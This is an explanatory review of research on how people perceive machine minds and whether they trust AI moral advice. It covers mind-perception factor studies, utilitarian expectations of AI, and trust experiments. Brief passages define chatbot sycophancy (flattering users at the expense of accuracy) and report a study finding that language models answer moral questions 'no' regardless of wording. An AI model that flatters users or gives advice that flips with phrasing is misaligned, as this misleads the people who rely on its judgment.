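# How folk beliefs about machine minds shape acceptance of AI value judgments

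## What kinds of mind do people see in a machine?

Folk beliefs about machine minds are the views that people without special training hold about what computers, robots and AI programs can think and feel. Psychologists study them under the name mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to another being, whether or not it has them. The best-known survey in the field dates from 2007 and included one robot alongside twelve humans, animals and other beings. Current studies ask about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Besides supplying facts, these chatbots give moral advice, decline some requests on ethical grounds and sometimes tell users that a plan is unkind. Whether users accept such judgments may depend partly on what they take the chatbot to be.

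People can react differently to the same chatbot reply depending on what kind of mind they think produced it. Suppose a tenant who wants to pay her rent late asks a chatbot to write a message falsely telling her landlord that she has lost her job. The chatbot declines to make the false claim and offers to draft an honest request for more time. If she thinks a crude filter reacted to a keyword, she will probably try different wording to get past it. If she thinks the chatbot understood what she was doing, she may feel caught out, or she may reconsider. She may also accept that it understood her and still resent a lesson in honesty from something that has never had to pay rent.

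*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* argues that fluent language leads people to infer an agent behind it, because communication only makes sense between agents. Even infants who cannot yet talk make this inference. The paper describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult chat to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. Grammar may also encourage people to see an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb already casts the program as an agent.

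Such findings describe people's perceptions of machines. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) state in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that when they describe machines as moral agents, they are making no claim about whether machines really have agency. Similarly, a survey can show whether most people think a chatbot can feel pain, but not whether any AI feels anything.

### Value judgments and two ways of reaching them

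An AI makes a value judgment whenever it says or does something that treats one thing as right, wrong, better or worse. The simplest form is a verdict, such as "that would be wrong". An AI can also advise a course of action, and one presented as a source of advice on ethical decisions is called an artificial moral advisor. It can also refuse all or part of a request. Some refusals reflect a lack of knowledge or ability rather than an ethical judgment, and users cannot always tell the difference.

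The tenant's chatbot refused and also gave advice. If it had written the false message but warned that the landlord might ask for proof, the warning would have been a caveat, a qualification attached to an answer that the AI does give. If the tenant had already sent the message and the chatbot had told her that this was unfair to the landlord, that would have been pushback, which is disagreement with, or moral criticism of, what a user says, plans or did. If the chatbot had instead assured her, because she wanted to hear it, that she had done nothing wrong, that would have been sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. All these forms raise the question of moral authority, the standing that people grant someone to make or voice moral judgments that others should heed.

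Value judgments also differ in the reasoning behind them. Psychologists often show this with a sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several. In a famous example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path, which will kill him. A utilitarian judgment is based on which option has the best total consequences, so the bystander should push, because one death is better than five. A rule-based, or deontological, judgment is based on duties, rights or prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. On that view, saving five people does not override the stranger's right not to be killed.

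Most everyday choices do not divide utilitarian and rule-based judges so sharply. A utilitarian could condemn the tenant's lie because of the harm it would do if the landlord found out, while a rule-based judge would condemn it even if nobody ever found out.

### The 2007 survey

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people see minds as differing only in degree, as earlier research had generally assumed, or also in kind. They put 13 characters on a website, each with a photograph and a short description. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Gray and colleagues told respondents that Kismet picked up social signals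 and responded with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles", but the description did not suggest that it could hold a conversation.

Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. Each respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on that capacity, using a five-point scale that ran from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more" for the other. Six further surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, all volunteers who had come across the site online.

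Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying scales can replace many separate ratings. The researchers first averaged the responses to give each capacity 13 scores, one per character, and then correlated each capacity's scores with every other's. If the characters who score high on hunger also score high on fear, and the low scorers match as well, the two sets of scores carry nearly the same information and one factor can replace both. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation of a single capacity, so a factor with an eigenvalue below 1 is hardly worth keeping. Two factors had eigenvalues above 1. The larger had an eigenvalue of 15.85 out of a possible 18, or 88 per cent of the variation, and the smaller had 1.46, or 8 per cent.

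The last step, called rotation, turns the two factors until each capacity lines up as closely as possible with one of them. A capacity's loading on a factor measures how closely they line up, with 1 as a perfect match. Hunger loaded 0.97 on the first factor and 0.15 on the second, and fear, pain and pleasure also loaded mainly on the first. Self-control loaded 0.18 on the first and 0.97 on the second, and morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought also loaded mainly on the second.

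The researchers named the first factor experience, the perceived capacity to feel, as in pain, fear or joy. They named the second agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan, communicate and act. (Some studies, among them Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, use "intelligence" for a closely related set of ratings.)

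People rated the robot Kismet between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency, but about level with a dead woman on experience, according to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). They also saw much agency and little experience in God.

The two factors are less distinct than their names suggest. Consciousness loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought was almost as evenly divided. Because one factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, the characters differed mostly along a single dimension, from less mind to more. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, based on four studies in which every participant rated the whole range of entities. A single dimension suits machines poorly, though, because it can't properly represent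 a being with more agency than a chimpanzee and about as much feeling as a corpse.

### Blame and protection

The two factors correlated strongly with different personal judgments about morality. When respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues linked this pattern to a distinction they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them.

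Ordinary cases make it plausible that blame depends on agency, which includes foresight and restraint, and that protection depends on the capacity to feel. People blame a driver who could have foreseen an accident and slowed down, but they do not blame a baby who pulls a lamp onto someone's foot, because a baby cannot foresee the result or hold back. Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, even though the dog cannot plan for next week.

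A later theory, moral typecasting, holds that people cast a being as either agent or patient, so that more of one role means less of the other. Evidence on machines fits this theory poorly. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis had 1,163 people judge descriptions of artificial beings that varied at random on 11 features. The ability to express emotion and the capacity for moral judgment did the most to make harming the being seem wrong. The 2007 results would predict the effect of emotional expression. But under typecasting, the capacity for moral judgment marks a being as an agent, so it should make people less inclined to protect it.

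Perceived agency is also less closely linked to blame when the target is an AI. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. For the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as perceived agency did, and it was a stronger predictor for AIs than for the other entities.

People who blame a machine do not necessarily treat it as a moral authority. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Someone can hold a self-driving car responsible for a crash without wanting its opinion on honesty, so we can only infer from these ratings whether people would accept an AI's moral judgments.

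### Body, heart and mind

The main rival to the two-factor account grew out of an objection to method. In the 2007 study, each respondent compared many characters on one capacity. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue that this design shows how people sort beings but reveals little about how they sort capacities. In their first two studies, each with about 400 American adults, each participant instead rated a single character, either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. They chose beetles and robots because people disagree about both. If the participants who credit a robot with pride also tend to credit it with guilt, the two capacities belong together in people's minds. A third study showed the beetle and the robot side by side, and a fourth used 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

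All four studies produced three factors:

- Body covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and also, to the researchers' surprise, free will.
- Heart covers embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with understanding how others feel, self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- Mind covers remembering, seeing, communicating, making choices and working toward a goal.

When Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey with its original design, they found the same two factors. The findings therefore disagree because participants answered different questions, and both can be right. The researchers suggest that people use one scheme to compare beings and the other to think about what a mind consists of.

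Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three factors, using a different pool of capacities, but they divide the mind differently. They are affect, moral and mental regulation (values, obligations, deliberation, choice), and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering, communicating).

| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues | Malle |
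|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain | Experience | Body | Affect |
| Feeling pride | Experience (narrowly) | Heart | Moral and mental regulation |
| Telling right from wrong, having values | Agency | Heart | Moral and mental regulation |
| Planning, working toward a goal | Agency | Mind | Moral and mental regulation |
| Remembering | Agency | Mind | Reality interaction |

The third row of the table, telling right from wrong, matters most for machines that make value judgments. In the 2007 results, this capacity loaded 0.93 on agency. People who credit a machine with memory and planning should then also credit it with some moral understanding, even if they think it feels little or nothing. In the first of the 2017 studies, the same capacity loaded 0.62 on heart and 0.31 on mind, which groups it with guilt and pride. People who see things this way can think a machine is extremely clever and still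 doubt that it knows right from wrong. The robot ratings fit this pattern. Participants readily agreed that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, but rejected the idea that it could tell right from wrong.

The 2017 design is probably the better guide on this point, because only one of the 13 characters in the 2007 study was a machine. Robots could have departed from the general pattern without changing the factors much. When researchers have asked people about the 2007 capacities in robots, morality has tended to separate from agency. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) found both original factors, but morality grouped with experience. In the first of two experiments in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, morality and the understanding of emotion formed a third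 factor, although the second experiment produced the usual two.

The separation of thinking from bodily feeling is much more stable. In *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues found it in both adults and children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu.

### Where language models fall

In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) collected ratings from 529 people, which yielded factors called Thinking and Experience. People rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots but below adults on Thinking, and below everything except robots on Experience. Compared with Kismet, the robot of 2007, people see much more intellect in ChatGPT but hardly any more feeling.

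Ladak and colleagues' results agree with Stone's on feeling but seem to directly contradict them on agency. Their participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure no differently from a rock's, and rated all 14 AI systems below an ant on agency. The highest-rated system, Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored 39 for agency on a scale from 0 to 100, where an adult human scored 94. ChatGPT scored lower than Cicero.

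The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. Ladak and colleagues measured agency with two items, one about making plans and working toward goals and one about self-control. A human toddler scored about the same as Cicero, so a low score hardly means that people think someone is unintelligent. People seem to think ChatGPT can reason well when asked but has few aims of its own and no impulses to restrain. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* repeats the literature's usual summary, "moderate agency", which blurs that difference.

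Ratings on the three-part scheme look similar. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked American adults with little or no knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The 118 participants who saw no introductory video gave average ratings of 4.58 for mind, 2.48 for heart and 1.63 for body. The heart average is probably a little high, because Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities by the results of the fourth 2017 study, and that grouping put "doing computations" and "reasoning about things" under heart. Those two were rated highest of the twelve heart capacities. Telling right from wrong came third, ahead of understanding how others feel and well ahead of feeling embarrassed or depressed.

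## Why do people expect an AI to maximise outcomes, and does it cost the AI trust?

People who see a chatbot as clever but unfeeling might expect it to settle moral questions by adding up harms and benefits. Psychologists often report that people "expect" machines to be utilitarian, but this can mean three different things. It can mean that people predict an AI will choose whichever option has the best total consequences. It can also mean that people want the AI to choose that option and blame it if it does not. Or it can mean that people judge the AI itself mainly by how much harm it did, and less by what it was trying to do.

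A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Suppose a hospital lets an AI decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. The daughter of the older patient may expect the AI to pick the younger one, who is more likely to survive, and still think that choice is wrong because her father arrived first. If the AI instead misreads her father's records and sends him home, she may condemn it for the result, even though nobody meant him harm.

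### What people want a machine to do

Malle and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2015, when they had participants read about a human or a robot that had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save four. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it wrong. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot almost as much for not acting as for acting.

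Judgements of permissibility, wrongness and blame concern what a robot should do, so these results are evidence of what people prefer. What people predict a robot will do came in as a possible explanation. According to *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), Malle and colleagues thought people might blame a robot less for the sacrifice partly because they expected it to make that choice.

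In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the kind of robot people picture. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. A repairman, a repair robot or an "advanced state-of-the-art Artificial Intelligence" can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid, while its description stayed the same. In the first experiment, participants who read a neutral wording gave the repairman an average of 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. The mechanical robot got 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for leaving it alone. The humanoid robot and the AI, like the repairman, got more blame for switching the train than for leaving it alone.

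The difference between the human and the mechanical robot was inconsistent. It disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner", which drew attention to the victim. It also did not appear in the second experiment, which had 941 participants. In the third, it reappeared for a robot described only in words, but it was not statistically significant when participants saw drawings.

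The result most relevant to chatbots is that people judged the AI without a robot body much as they judged the repairman. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues suspect that most people had no clear mental picture of an "AI" and did not know how to evaluate its choices. Far more people have a picture of one now, so the result may not hold today. Still, findings about mechanical robots do not necessarily apply to chatbots.

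Studies in other countries give mixed results. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar blame judgments in Japan and the United States. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude in their review of such dilemmas that people usually blame a human more for sacrificing one person than for letting several die, and that this difference disappears or reverses for a machine. Experiments with Chinese undergraduates did not find this pattern. Hedrih (2023) reports in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* that students who read a trolley dilemma judged the human's decision more moral than the AI's, whichever decision it was, and blamed the AI more. In the footbridge dilemma, they condemned pushing the man whether a human or an AI did it.

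Blame is also an imperfect guide to what people want, because they can blame a human and a machine differently even when they want both to do the same thing. *AI in the Sky* describes a dilemma in which either a human drone pilot or one of two artificial agents decides whether to carry out a lethal military strike. More than 80 per cent of participants said that the agent should launch the missile, and they applied this norm to human and machine alike, but they distributed blame differently. The paper attributes this difference to the weaker place that machines seem to have in social structures. A human pilot can, for example, point to a commander's orders, an excuse that people may find less natural for a machine.

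### Cars, lifeboats and nurses

Driving dilemmas offer more evidence about what people prefer, because people can imagine an autonomous car facing one. Several studies suggest that people want humans and machines to make the same choices in road accidents, according to *Humans, machines, and double standards?* In two more recent experiments in China, the preference for saving more lives was, if anything, stronger when a human was driving.

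*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) asked 254 people about a car that another vehicle had knocked out of control. Either a human driver or an autonomous system could keep going and hit two pedestrians, or swerve and hit one. Participants rated permissibility on a five-point scale, before and after learning what the decision-maker chose. Averaged over both ratings, the human scored 4.02 for swerving and 3.03 for keeping going, while the AI scored 2.94 and 2.43. The human therefore gained about one point for hitting fewer people and the AI about half a point, though the difference between these gains narrowly missed statistical significance.

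In the second experiment, with 269 participants, the only way to save the two pedestrians was to send the car off a cliff and kill its driver. The human driver again scored higher for the utilitarian choice, but the AI gained no reliable advantage from it. Participants also felt more contempt, anger and disgust towards an AI that made this choice than towards a human who did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human sacrifices himself, whereas the AI sacrifices somebody else. Even so, the results don't support the idea that people hold machines in particular to a utilitarian standard.

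Rescue dilemmas give stronger evidence against that idea. In most trolley stories, the utilitarian option is to act and the rule-based option is to do nothing, so a preference for utilitarian robots could be a preference for robots that act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* removes this ambiguity with a case in which a rescuer must save either one innocent accident victim or the two people who caused the accident. Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent person. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a version at sea, in which people disapproved when the robot saved two drunk people who had caused the emergency, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

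*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* also found that people accept a human nurse who forces medication on a patient but object when a machine does the same. They accept both human and machine nurses who disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. The general reluctance that Bigman and Gray documented in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* does not by itself explain why people accept the disobedient machine. In these cases people seem to want machines to respect innocence and consent, even when ignoring them might do more good.

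### Judging machines by their results

There is firmer evidence that people judge machines by outcomes. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether this depends on the kind of mind people see in the machine. They analysed responses from 625 people in Britain who read about Alice, described as either a human or one of four machines. A few words in each machine's description suggested high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then judged Alice's conduct in nine scenarios, such as digging up a grave without noticing it or giving women lower pay rises than equally good men.

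For each scenario, participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional the action was. Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to estimate a simple equation:

W = c + aH + bI + dHI

Here W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, each on a scale from 0 to 1. a is how much harm adds to wrongness when the act is wholly unintended, and b is how much intention adds when there is no harm. The last term allows intended harm to add more than harm and intention would separately, and c is the starting level. For humans, a was 0.204 and b was 0.372. For all the machines combined, a was higher, at 0.334, and b was lower, at 0.216.

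Changing the machine's agency moved these numbers. The equations that Zhang and colleagues estimated give the following wrongness scores for a severe accident and for an equally severe, fully intended harm:

| Who did it | Severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | Severe intended harm (H = 1, I = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| High-agency machine | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.58 | 0.80 |

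People excuse a human for an accident far more readily than they excuse a low-agency machine, and they treat a high-agency machine almost like a human. This makes sense if people consider intention only when they believe the agent can form one. They would then judge a machine that cannot plan mainly by the damage it causes.

No effect of experience was statistically significant in both versions of the analysis, so people did not reliably treat a machine more like a human because they thought it could feel. However, Zhang and colleagues checked their agency descriptions with three ratings, one of which was the ability to tell right from wrong. Many people group that ability with guilt and pride, so the effect of agency may come partly from perceived moral understanding as well as from planning.

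Bonnefon and colleagues review findings from real uses of AI that fit this pattern. People blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, and they judge the crash as more severe. But they are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is, possibly because they suspect the person of discriminating on purpose.

None of this shows that people think machines reason as utilitarians. Someone can judge a self-driving car by the injuries it causes and still want it to follow the traffic code without exception. When Zhang and colleagues write that people judge AI "using a utilitarian moral philosophy", they are describing the standard people apply to the machine, not the standard people think the machine applies.

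### Moral advisors with and without a pulse

Myers and Everett measured the prediction more directly in four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. They studied advice, which is closer to what chatbots provide than switching trains. Earlier research had found that people distrust humans who endorse the utilitarian answer in sacrificial dilemmas, and Myers and Everett wanted to know whether people would also distrust an artificial moral advisor that endorsed it.

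In Study 1, 1,008 participants each read two dilemmas. In one, the victim's death was the means of saving others, as when people hiding from soldiers must smother a crying baby to avoid being found. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one. Participants first gave their own answer and then read an advisor's. Half saw two human experts, and half saw two AI advisors. In each pair, one advisor appealed to "the greater good" and the other to the principle that "killing people is just wrong".

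Participants trusted the AI advisors less than humans who gave identical advice. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues and would blame a person more for following its advice. Still, they tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

Utilitarian advice lowered trust in the advisor when the death was a means of saving others, but raised it when the death was a side effect. This is partly because people trust advisors who agree with them. When the death was a side effect, 70.3 per cent of participants favoured the sacrifice themselves, compared with 42.3 per cent when it was a means. After Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advisor, participants trusted the rule-based advisors more in both types of dilemma.

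#### Harming people and helping strangers

Psychologists distinguish two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm means harming an innocent person to bring about a better total result. Impartial beneficence means giving everyone's interests equal weight, with no priority for oneself, family or friends. Classical utilitarianism requires both, but ordinary people who accept one are only slightly more likely to accept the other.

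Study 2 tested this distinction with 1,030 new participants. Each person read one dilemma about killing and one about helping. In one helping dilemma, a woman can spend a week building houses for charity, as she had planned, or keep her lonely mother company while she is stuck at home after an operation. In the other, a man can give to a malaria charity that would save many children abroad, or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants were even less utilitarian about helping than about killing. In the helping dilemmas, 21.9 per cent favoured the impartial option, while 45 per cent favoured the sacrifice in the killing dilemmas.

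Participants again trusted AI less than humans, and utilitarian advisors less than rule-based ones, in both kinds of dilemma. The penalty for impartial beneficence disappeared after adjusting for whether participants agreed with the advisor. People apparently distrusted advisors who told the woman to build houses because they disagreed with that advice. The penalty for instrumental harm remained after the adjustment, which suggests that people also judge the character of someone who recommends killing, even when they agree with the recommendation.

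That remaining penalty was larger for human advisors than for AI. Myers and Everett suggest that AI could therefore raise options that deserve consideration but that a human would avoid mentioning for fear of looking callous. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because in Study 1, which used the same two dilemmas about killing as a means, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

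Study 2 also measured what participants expected, by asking how surprising they found the advice. Rule-based advice surprised them more when it came from an AI, and utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from a human. Participants trusted surprising advice less. An AI that recommends the sacrifice therefore gives advice that people expect but dislike. An AI that rejects it gains trust because people prefer that advice, but loses some trust because they didn't expect it.

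#### Guessing which advisor is the AI

The last two studies reversed the procedure. Participants read several advisors' answers to different versions of one dilemma and rated how much they trusted each advisor. Myers and Everett waited until after the ratings to tell them that at least one advisor was an AI, and then asked which advisor was most likely to be one.

Study 3a, with 189 participants, used the crying baby dilemma. One advisor always refused to sacrifice the baby. Another changed its answer when the number of people in hiding rose from five to 100. A third, erratic advisor ignored the number of people but approved of the killing when the father used a pillow instead of his hand. Participants judged the erratic advisor most likely to be an AI and the one that always refused most likely to be human.

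None of those three was consistently utilitarian, so participants had no chance to pick such an advisor. Study 3b, with 377 participants, added one. In the new dilemma, a bomber offers to spare an office if an employee kills a colleague chosen at random. The four advisors answered as follows:

| Advisor | Kill one to save 5 | Same choice, but a woman must decide | Kill one to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
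| Consistently utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistently rule-based | No | No | No |
| Sensitive to numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Erratic | No | Yes | No |

This time, 48.5 per cent of participants picked the consistently utilitarian advisor as the most likely to be an AI, almost twice the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The consistently rule-based advisor was the one most often picked as the human, by 38.2 per cent. Participants also trusted it most, even more than the advisor that took the numbers into account, and they trusted the erratic advisor least.

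The 48.5 per cent is easy to misread, because guessing that a utilitarian advisor is an AI differs from predicting that an AI advisor will be utilitarian. Suppose someone believes that 30 per cent of AIs and 10 per cent of humans are consistently utilitarian. If AIs and humans are equally common, this person should put the odds that a consistently utilitarian advisor is an AI at three to one, even though they think most AIs are not consistently utilitarian. Studies 2 and 3b therefore show that people think utilitarian advice is more typical of AI than of humans, but not that people think most AIs give it.

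#### The cost in trust

Myers and Everett suggest that people may dislike machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian. Even when participants agreed with an advisor's recommendation, they thought future disagreement was more likely if the advisor was an AI than if it was a human. This would make sense if they assumed the AI was utilitarian and had only happened to agree with them this time. Participants who expected future agreement also trusted their advisor more.

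But participants also trusted AI less than humans when it gave rule-based advice, and in Study 2 this gap was largest when the advice was unsurprising. So an AI does not earn the same trust as a human simply by giving the advice people expect. Myers and Everett did not ask participants directly how utilitarian they thought AI was, or test whether that belief explained the difference in trust. The claim that giving utilitarian advice lowers trust is therefore well supported, at least for instrumental harm, but it is still only a plausible guess that AI loses trust merely because people expect it to give such advice.

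All of these are ratings of imaginary advisors. Nobody in the four studies had to make a decision with an AI's help, and a rating of four out of seven doesn't show whether a person would follow the advisor's advice.

### Calculation without feeling, and other explanations

The usual explanation for why people expect an AI to maximise outcomes starts with how they think humans decide. Dual-process theory, as Dong and colleagues describe it, holds that people balance reasoning and emotion in moral decisions. On the footbridge, reasoning favours saving five lives over one, while horror at pushing a man to his death weighs against it. If people see AI as able to reason but unable to feel, they should expect it to decide by reasoning alone. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues offer a similar account of the mechanical robot, whose appearance may make people think of an agent that is more rational and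 less troubled by guilt or reputation.

Surveys show that people credit language models with much more thinking than feeling, and Myers and Everett show that people associate utilitarian advice with AI. The connection between these two findings is largely an inference. Myers and Everett did not ask what their participants thought an AI could feel. In their third experiment, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked what robots in general can feel, but the answers were uniformly low and did not depend on which agent a participant had read about. Zhang and colleagues varied how much feeling participants perceived in a machine, but asked them how wrong its actions were, not what they expected it to choose. A direct test would describe the same AI as able or unable to feel and ask people to predict its answer to a sacrificial dilemma.

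The evidence is mixed for one of at least three rival explanations, that people think of AI as rule-bound because computers are known for following instructions to the letter. If so, the advisor that never makes an exception to the ban on killing should seem the most like a machine, but it seemed the most human in both studies that tested this. Rigidity may still be part of the stereotype, because the advisor that participants most often took for an AI in Study 3b was just as inflexible, and "always save the greater number" is also a rule. People may expect a machine to apply a formula without exceptions and assume that the formula is to save the most lives.

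People may also think of AI as erratic, reacting to irrelevant details because it has no real understanding. Study 3a supported this, but only when there was no utilitarian advisor. When there was one, participants mostly suspected that advisor of being the AI, and they rated the erratic advisor about as likely to be human as the consistently rule-based one. People may hold both images of AI, with the image of a calculating machine being the stronger.

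People might also see AI as a kind of impartial official. This would explain the prediction without appealing to missing feelings, because people expect a good civil servant to set personal ties aside too. It also implies that impartial advice should earn an AI trust. Myers and Everett cite an experiment with 23,000 participants in 22 countries, in which political leaders gained trust by endorsing impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. In Study 2, however, impartial advice lowered trust in AI advisors, as it did for human advisors, and made no difference after adjustment for agreement. This was a hard test of the explanation, because the dilemmas concerned a lonely mother and a school fundraiser, and few people want an official to decide whether they visit their mother. An official ought to be impartial when allocating vaccines, so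 impartial advice might do more for trust in an AI that advised a health ministry.

Research on humans suggests why believing that an AI has no feelings could affect whether people trust it, as well as what they expect it to choose. Myers and Everett discuss earlier work which found that people distrust a utilitarian less if that person says the decision was very difficult, perhaps because the difficulty shows that the victim mattered to them. An AI can say the same thing, but people who believe it feels nothing have little reason to believe it. Whether saying so would reduce distrust of an AI is an open question that would be easy to test.

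### Are language models utilitarian?

The participants in these studies mostly judged machines from stories. Myers and Everett avoided the look of ChatGPT so people would not think too much about existing tools. Current chatbots have little in common with a machine that computes the best outcome. They learn from human writing, which is full of promises, rights and prohibitions as well as arguments about the greater good, and their developers then train them to give acceptable answers. A developer can make a model argue from a single moral theory, but general-purpose models are not built to do this. Myers and Everett mention one chatbot trained on the works of the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer.

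*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how several language models and a representative sample of Americans responded to the same moral dilemmas. The models leaned away from the utilitarian stereotype. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the human participants. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. In other dilemmas, which pitted self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. They were thus reluctant to cause harm for a good result but willing to make sacrifices for others, which resembles impartial beneficence without instrumental harm.

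A bias towards inaction differs from respect for moral rules, because doing nothing can break a rule, such as keeping a promise to help a friend move house. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may advise against reporting a colleague's theft when asked "Should I report it?" and against staying silent when asked "Should I keep quiet?" Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and since the biases probably came from training, different training could remove or reverse them.

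A user who expects cold calculation will be surprised when a chatbot advises against the sacrifice. Myers and Everett's results suggest that this surprise would reduce trust and the rule-based advice would increase it, but they do not show which effect would be larger. If users notice the "no" bias, it is likely to damage trust more than the surprise does, because a chatbot whose moral advice changes with the wording of the question behaves much like the erratic advisor, which participants trusted least.

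## Why do people think a moral judge must be able to feel?

Some people would object that an AI cannot judge right and wrong because it feels nothing, even if it answered every moral question sensibly. This objection is puzzling because respondents to the 2007 survey linked the capacity to feel mainly with deserving protection. A dog can feel pain, for example, but nobody considers it a moral judge. It is unclear why something that decides how to treat others would need to feel anything itself.

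Weisman et al. and Ladak et al. later collected ratings that link feeling with moral judgment, but these correlations don't explain why people connect the two.

### What feeling might contribute

One explanation is empathy. Bigman and Gray describe it as feeling pain on behalf of others and argue that it is a core element of moral judgment. A nurse who winces when a child cries has a reason to stop what she is doing, even if no rule requires it. Bigman and Gray also cite work that ties psychopaths' poor moral decisions to a lack of emotion. Psychopaths are only loosely comparable to machines, though. They usually want money and status as much as anyone else and have little concern for others to restrain them, whereas a machine that feels nothing presumably wants neither.

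People may also think that only a being with feelings can grasp what harm is. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, argues that social and emotional abilities allow an agent to understand how its actions affect others. A manager who has never felt humiliated might know that public reprimands make staff resign and still not see why the reprimands are wrong. But someone can understand harm without caring about it, as a torturer does.

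Finally, a person who can suffer has something at stake. Someone who judges badly may feel guilty, lose friends or go to prison. Joo points out that AIs do not face the consequences that blame has for people. Yet people also distrust judges with too much at stake, and a court would not let a judge try her own brother. Perhaps they want a judge who is vulnerable to the kind of harm in question but has nothing to gain from the verdict, in which case an AI would meet only the second condition.

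In the Sentience Institute podcast interview *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), Gray describes a nervous patient in a hospital gown whose robot doctor recommends the treatment most likely to work. Gray thinks the patient would rather hear from someone who recognises the fear and cares about the outcome. His example combines two possible reasons for this preference. The patient may doubt an unfeeling doctor's judgment, or may trust it and still want sympathy.

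### Nine studies from before chatbots

Bigman and Gray published their nine studies in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. The machines in the studies did not chat with anyone. They included CompNet, which was pictured as a supercomputer in one study, and HealthComp, a statistics-based hospital system. The researchers recruited participants in the United States and Canada through an online work platform.

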